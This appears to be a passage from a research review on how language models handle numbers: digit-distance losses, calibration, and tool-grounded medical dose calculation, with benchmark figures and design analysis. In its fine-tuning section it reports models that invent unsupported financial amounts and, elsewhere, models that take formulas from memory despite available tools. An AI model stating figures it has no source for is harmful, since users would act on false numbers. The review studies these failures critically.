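Ordinary training on text treats all wrong digits alike. If the correct digit is 5, a 4 costs as much as a 9 with the same probabilities. Number Token Loss, which *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes in two versions, adds a penalty for distance. One version squares the gap between the correct digit and the average predicted digit. It has an obvious hole, since an even split between 1 and 9 averages 5 and costs nothing. The other version adds up the distances:

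penalty = Σ p_i × |i − correct digit|

*DEL* (2026) proposes another loss of this kind and notes that the second version is generally more accurate. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses a related method that gives nearby digits partial credit.

However, comparing numbers digit by digit can misjudge how far apart they are. If the true value is 1000, the answer 2000 is off by 1 in a single digit, while 0999 is off by a total of 28 across its four digits, even though its value is off by only 1. A later version, whose formula appears in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, gives the leading digits more weight and adds penalties based on the whole number.

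These losses are designed to improve accuracy, and the distance penalty can work against calibration. Suppose 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely to be correct. A model that gives each a probability of one third has an average penalty of 0.89, while one that puts all its probability on 5 has an average of 0.67. The penalty favors false certainty, like the old influenza score. Developers add it to the ordinary loss, which is proper, so the combined loss favors false certainty less strongly. Partial credit has the opposite fault, because it trains the model to put some probability on 4 and 6 even when the digit is certainly 5.

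### How fine-tuning taught a model to invent figures

More training on numbers can also make a model state numbers when it has none to state. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 examples of financial writing and had it summarize 240 financial texts. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts. Li and Liu sorted unsupported claims by how hard they are to detect:

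| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, overt | An amount with a currency that isn't in the source | "USD 1.3 billion" |
| 2, covert-explicit | An absolute quantity without a currency that isn't in the source | "3.3 billion" |
| 3, covert-implicit | An unsupported claim about a trend or level, or an unsupported percentage | "maintained stable debt levels" |

The share of summaries with an overt error rose from 5.4% to 82.5%. Adding 500 financial questions and 2,000 calculation exercises raised the share to 90.8%. The abstract gives 98%, but the tables don't support that figure. Level 2 errors rose from 3.3% to 34.6% and then to 45.8%. The level 3 figures are unreliable because the automatic detector flagged many faithful paraphrases by the original model.

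The trained models inserted stock phrases whatever the text was about. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of summaries after the first round of training and in none before it. One source reported that data center revenue had grown by 142%, but the trained model wrote that the company's revenue was USD 1.3 billion and had grown by 13%.

Li and Liu conclude that training in calculation weakens restraint further, but their evidence is mixed. On texts with no amounts, where restraint matters most, overt errors fell from 96.7% to 90.0% when they added the questions and exercises. The overall increase came from texts that contained amounts. They also trained a control model on 3,500 examples of financial writing, to match the larger amount of training, and it made overt errors in only 64.6% of summaries. But that model often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left less room for inventions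 and so makes the exercises look worse by comparison than they should.

The first increase is far too large for such doubts to matter. It probably occurred because nearly all the training examples contained figures, so the model learned that a summary should have some. CARE-PPO reports a similar effect. With the linear reward, an answer without a number lost 500 points, and the 4B model responded to 29.2% of unrelated requests with a carbohydrate estimate. The share was 7.6% with the Gaussian reward, which gave such answers 0 points, and 73% after training on worked examples. A developer who wants a model to withhold a dose when it lacks the patient's weight therefore needs examples, or a reward, in which giving no number is the right answer.

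### From one quantity to another

Calibration learned on one task carries over only partly to others. Damani and colleagues tested their models on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and math. RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21 on these, better than the 0.46 for ordinary training and 0.40 for the untrained model, but still seven times the 0.03 it achieved on the kind of question it was trained on.

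For quantities, the tests cover smaller differences between training and test data. Dhaliwal and colleagues took models trained on English meal descriptions and tested them in five other languages, and took models trained on appliance prices and tested them on electronics. The critic still ranked the answers better than the other signals did, but the answers themselves became much less accurate. For the 8B model with the linear reward, the average carbohydrate error rose from 11.43 g to 20.64 g in the new languages.

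Nobody seems to have trained a model on distances and tested its confidence in doses. Such training may transfer poorly. A model could learn to lower its confidence in every answer, which would have helped with company finances in Renda and colleagues' test but worsened the underconfidence about salaries. It could also learn which places it tends to get wrong, which is useless for drugs. A general method of judging how familiar a number is would transfer better, and the RLCR results suggest that models learn something like this. One could test transfer by training a model on all but one of several kinds of quantity, then comparing coverage on the omitted kind with coverage on the rest.

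## Calculators, databases and code as the source of the number

A developer can have a model look up or calculate a number instead of training it to judge how well it remembers the number. This is called grounding, and it removes some kinds of error almost entirely. Most of the remaining errors come from the inputs the model gives the calculation, and the result looks just as exact when those inputs are wrong.

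### From 44 pounds to 300 milligrams

A parent asks how much medicine to give a child who weighs 44 lb, and the rule for the drug is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. A grounded system reaches the answer in six steps:

| Step | In the example | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule | 15 mg/kg, from a drug database | A misremembered rule | The rule for another drug, age group or edition |
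| Extract the inputs | Weight: 44 lb | Very little | A misread, outdated or invented value |
| Convert units | 44 ÷ 2.205 ≈ 20 kg | A wrong conversion factor | A wrong unit on the input |
| Execute | 15 × 20 = 300 mg | Slips in arithmetic | A bug in the calculator |
| Check plausibility | 20 kg suits a six-year-old | Impossible values | Wrong values that are possible |
| Report | 300 mg, for a child of 20 kg (44 lb) | Hidden assumptions | A reader who skips the inputs |

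If the model reads a weight of 44 lb as 44 kg, the calculator multiplies 15 mg/kg by 44 kg and returns 660 mg. The arithmetic is correct, but the dose is 2.2 times too high.

Whether a later step catches this depends on how the model made the mistake. If it passes "44 lb" to a calculator that expects kilograms, a unit check can convert the value or reject it. If it passes "44 kg", the unit is correct and the check finds no error. A cap of 1,000 mg per dose wouldn't help either, because 660 mg is below it. Comparing the weight with the child's age would help if the system knows the age, since 44 kg is more typical of a twelve-year-old. Otherwise the last safeguard is the reported answer, because a parent who reads "for a child of 44 kg (97 lb)" will probably notice the mistake.

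### What lookup fixes and what code fixes

Most of the evidence on grounded calculation comes from medical calculators, which are standard formulas and scoring rules for estimating, for example, kidney function or stroke risk. *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 patient notes, each with a question that one of 55 calculators can answer. Results from most formulas had to be within 5% of the reference answer, while dates and scores had to match exactly. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got 20.8% right when it answered directly and 50.9% when the prompt included a worked example. Only 40 of the questions were about doses (converting between opioids or between steroids), and GPT-4 got 15 of those right with the worked example.

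These figures are out of date, and they don't show which step failed. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, September 2025) removed 108 faulty questions and had a language model grade the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. An answer counted as correct only if all four were right, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Part of that drop must come from stricter rounding rules, which required an answer with two decimals to be within 0.005 of the correct result instead of within 5%.

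They also built a pipeline called MedRaC, which finds the formula in a library and has the model write Python code for the calculation. They tested each half separately with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The number of errors of each kind on the 940 remaining questions was:

| Kind of error | Written reasoning | Formula lookup only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
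| Arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 107 | 181 | 83 |
| Calculating without a required input | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |

Code removed most of the arithmetic errors but did nothing for wrong formulas. It also did little for unit errors, which fell much more when the model could see the formula, presumably because the formula came with its units. With code alone, the model went ahead without a required input even more often than before. The last two kinds of error, which depend on reading the note, fell by only about a quarter even with both tools. (The judge model's labels matched those of experts only 73% to 90% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.)

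Newer models show the same pattern. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added the calculator's specification to the prompt, and GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Adding step-by-step instructions raised it by another half point. The model could run Python in both conditions and may have done so without being told to, so most of the gain came from having the right rule. Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the benchmark mainly tested memory for formulas, which doctors don't need.

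A model can choose the right calculator but use an old version of it. Doctors have used both a 2009 and a 2021 version of one common kidney formula, and a model that recalls the older one will do the arithmetic correctly but with an outdated formula. The model may also use the wrong input, such as a blood value from the wrong hospital stay when the notes describe several.

### When the model has to find the data itself

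In these tests the question names the calculator and the note contains the data, but real requests are vaguer. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) has 118 tasks in which a user asks, for example, how much risk a patient is at without naming a score. The model has to decide which calculators apply and query a simulated hospital database for the inputs. The database holds 49,419 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymized records, along with patients invented for the tasks. The model can also search the web and run Python.

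Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 23 models tested. It chose 66.7% of the right calculators and found 71.1% of the required data, but only 33.9% of its results were correct. Results can be correct much less often than individual inputs, because a calculator needs all its inputs. If each input has an independent 71% chance of being right, three inputs are all right only 36% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also found that models often avoided the tools:

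| Model | Python runs per task | Web searches per task | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.93 | 0.08 | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.68 | 0.10 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.92 | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.41 | 0.08 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 3.1% |
| CalcMate-4B | 7.32 | 8.16 | 15.0% |

GPT-5 almost never ran code and still did about as well as Sonnet 4.5, which ran it regularly. Llama ran nearly as much code as Opus and got almost everything wrong. So arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle for the strong models. The near absence of web searches seems more worrying to me as a design matter, because Opus usually ran its calculation in Python but took the rule from memory.

 

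CalcMate-4B is Qwen3-4B trained on examples in which every rule is looked up and every calculation is run in code. Training raised its accuracy from 3.1% to 15.0% and the share of required data it found from 9.3% to 71.1%, which equals Opus's share. The training also taught it to plan such tasks, so these gains can't all be attributed to tool use.

### Building the calculator before the patient arrives

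A model that writes new code for every patient can make a new mistake each time. The system in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, from October 2026, prepares its calculators in advance. It retrieves each calculator's rule from medical websites, and GPT-5.5 turns it into a Python function. The system tests the function on eight solved examples, and GPT-5.5 gets up to four rounds to repair it. After that, the code doesn't change. For each patient, a small model (Qwen3-8B with extra training) only fills in a form with the inputs, and the function returns the answer.

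This system answered 86.73% of 1,100 questions correctly on a corrected release of MedCalc-Bench. The same small model got 69.46% without the calculators. When GPT-5.5 wrote the functions from memory, with no lookup and no repair, the figure was 73.27%, less than 4 points better than with no calculators.

Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 involved a wrong input and 66 came from the calculator or the form of its answer. In one case a patient took 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, and the question asked for the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, a stronger steroid. The function looked for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word and applied the factor for the wrong drug. It returned 4.89 mg, while the reference answer was 6.029 mg. (The reference is itself slightly low. The usual equivalence gives 6.11 mg, and someone apparently rounded 0.0375 to 0.037 along the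 way.)

A bug like this repeats for every patient on the same drug, so asking again can't reveal it. Eight random tests can also miss it. If a branch of the rule applies to one patient in ten, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight tests will use it. Choosing tests that cover every branch would be an easy improvement.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues put more effort into checking the inputs in *MedCalc-Pro* (July 2026). Their system tests whether every required value is present, has the right type and unit, and is one of the allowed options. It then compares the values with the patient's record. If any check fails, the model extracts the values again. The benchmark includes 62 cases in which one calculator needs the result of another, so an early error affects later results. Removing the checks lowered accuracy on these cases from 75.8% to 64.5%, a difference of only seven cases. On cases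 that need several calculators at once, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 53.4%.

Most errors on questions with a single calculator were still wrong values (468) or wrongly chosen options (386), and 75 unit errors also got through. Checks on form can't catch a false value like the child's "44 kg".

A plausibility check tests the value itself. In *LABFACTORY*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (September 2026) had Claude Opus 5 build complete systems for scientific tasks, including a set of 55 medical calculators. A model extracts each input and the passage that supports it, and the system requests a new extraction if a unit or value looks inconsistent. A judge model accepted 94.45% of the system's answers to 1,100 questions, but only 87.55% were exact text matches with the reference.

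That doesn't make it better than the October system, which was scored with the benchmark's official grader and used a much smaller model to read the notes. Wu and colleagues also reported only systems that had beaten a preset score, 85% here. They didn't test this one without its checks, so it's unknown how many errors the plausibility check caught.

### Wrong answer keys

Some of the errors in these tests are in the answer key. For the original MedCalc-Bench key, GPT-4 extracted values from most of the notes, medical professionals reviewed the values, and scripts calculated the results. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 faults in the scripts. One script misspelled the field for liver disease, so no patient got points for having it. Another used a factor of 0.13 to convert fentanyl patches into morphine equivalents. Current US guidance gives 2.4, so the script understated the opioid dose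 by a factor of about 18.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, recalculated the benchmark's answers with five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Doctors then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases, agreeing with the original answer in 10 and the new one in 37. The new key is clearly better, but it still has errors, and five runs of one model can share a mistake. Four leading models from early 2026 scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the old key, 16 to 23 points below their scores against the new one.

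An error in the key makes a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a share ε of the answers in the key is wrong, and the model's answers never happen to match the wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = (1 − ε) × true accuracy.

With ε = 0.27, a model that is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence will appear to be right only 66% of the time, which makes it look 24 points overconfident. At 50% confidence the false gap is 13.5 points, so the distortion is worst for the answers most likely to be correct. A perfectly calibrated model with a true accuracy of 85% would get an ECE of about 0.23.

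In practice, the faults and the distortion they cause cluster in certain calculators. But a model that has learned the answer key's mistakes will look better calibrated than it is. Training a model's confidence against this key would have the same problem, because the reward would teach it to state 66% where 90% is right. Ye and colleagues showed the effect on accuracy by training two copies of Qwen3-8B. On the cases that doctors had worked out, the copy trained on the old key averaged 38.4% accuracy and the copy trained on the new key averaged 51.9%.

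### Confidence after a tool call

None of these studies of medical calculators seems to have measured how confident the models were in their results. The best evidence on how tools affect confidence comes from trivia and math. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a prompt that offered a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. They looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong, where confidence should be low:

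| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (trivia) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (trivia) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (math) | Python | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 (math) | Python | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Code made it less confident in them, but its confidence was still 87%, which is far too high. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code gives feedback when something fails, such as an error message, while a search nearly always returns some text, which the model takes as support. They didn't test this explanation, the two tools were used on different kinds of questions, and the model was very small.

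Their other results suggest that the model's confidence depends little on how good its source is. After training with search, it answered 34.8% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly using an old copy of Wikipedia, with an ECE of 0.61. With a live web search, it answered 76.2% correctly, with an ECE of 0.21. If nearly all of the ECE is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with web search.

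Including confidence in the reward helped, but the results again depended on which reward was used. With the old copy of Wikipedia, the RLCR reward lowered the ECE to 0.03 but also lowered accuracy to 21.2%. Xuan and colleagues' own version, which always scores a right answer higher than a wrong one regardless of the stated confidence, gave an ECE of 0.19 and kept accuracy at 36.6%.

For this purpose, a dose calculator may behave more like a search than like other code. It returns an error if the weight is missing or is a word, but not if the weight is in the wrong unit. A model that receives "660 mg" from a calculator therefore has no more reason to trust its own reading of the weight than it had before.

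One could test this by planting faults in the source. *NOVA* (2026) sorts retrieved passages into those that support the right answer, those that support a wrong one, those on the same topic that don't settle the question, and irrelevant ones. For a dose, these might be the correct label, a page with a false limit, an article on the drug's history and a page about another subject. A well-calibrated model should be much less confident after reading the history or the unrelated page than after reading the label. The false limit is harder to detect, since a model can only doubt it if it knows something else about the drug or the page.

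### Carrying doubt from the inputs to the result

A calculator can't make its result more certain than its inputs. Say a model is 98% sure of the rule, 95% sure that it read the right weight and 90% sure of the unit. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all three are right is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.84,

and flawless arithmetic leaves it at 84%.

When an input is only imprecise, its error carries through the formula. If the parent's figure of 44 lb could be off by 4 lb, the dose could be off by 9%, or 27 mg. For a result f with several independent inputs x_i and small errors, the usual approximation is

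variance of f ≈ Σ (∂f/∂x_i)² × variance of x_i.

Running the calculator several times with different inputs shows, without calculus, how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. A common formula for kidney function in men is (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), where creatinine is measured in the blood. For a man of 87 who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4, it gives 25.2. If the true creatinine could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.5, the result ranges from 27.2 down to 23.6.

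Doubt about a unit needs different treatment. If the 44 has a 90% chance of meaning pounds and a 10% chance of meaning kilograms, the right dose is 300 mg or 660 mg. The average of the two would be wrong either way, so the system should ask the parent which unit they meant.

Uncertainty about a yes-or-no input can also lead to two possible results. One patient in the October test had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The model didn't infer high cholesterol from the drug, so it counted two risk factors instead of the three in the answer key, and the heart score came out as 4 instead of 5. When it's unclear whether the patient has high cholesterol, a system could run the calculator both ways and report "4, or 5 if the patient has high cholesterol". The systems described here pass a single value for each input, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty.

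### How much freedom to give the model

The loosest design lets the model decide whether to use a tool. This can work very well when the tools cover the task. In LimoBench, map tools raised a small model's score from 3% to 99%. But in MedMCP-Calc, models with the same freedom took rules from memory. Users also can't tell from the final number whether the model calculated it or guessed.

Requiring the model to use the tool removes that ambiguity and adds little work for a common calculation. It doesn't guarantee a better answer, because the model still supplies the inputs and, if it writes its own code, the rule. The October system's poor result with functions written from memory is the clearest example of this problem.

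A stricter design copies the number only from the tool's output. The October system does this, so the model that reads the note can't round the answer, move a decimal point or replace it with a memorized figure. But errors from bugs in the tool also reach the answer uncorrected, as with the hydrocortisone. A reasonable design would let a model flag the tool's number and block the answer, but not substitute its own number. No study seems to have compared these designs using the same model and the same questions.

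Any design needs a way to refuse when an input is missing. Among the 887 questions for which Ye and colleagues got a stable result, 66 had no valid answer, because the note lacked necessary information or the calculator didn't suit the patient. One question asked for a correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The original answer key gave a number for all 66, so a model that correctly declined to answer got no credit.

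Refusal is easiest to enforce in ordinary code, which can return nothing if the weight field is empty. This works only if the model leaves the field empty when it finds no weight. A check that repeatedly sends the model back to look for a weight could lead it to invent one. In DoseBench, giving models a sheet of drug facts made most of them worse at noticing missing information. The instructions must also distinguish "not mentioned" from "no". The October system records a yes-or-no condition as false if the note doesn't support it, which is sensible for most scoring rules but risky for something like an allergy.

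For a parent, the most useful refusal is one that asks for the missing information, such as "How much does your child weigh, and is that in pounds or kilograms?" Zhao and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't test such follow-up questions.
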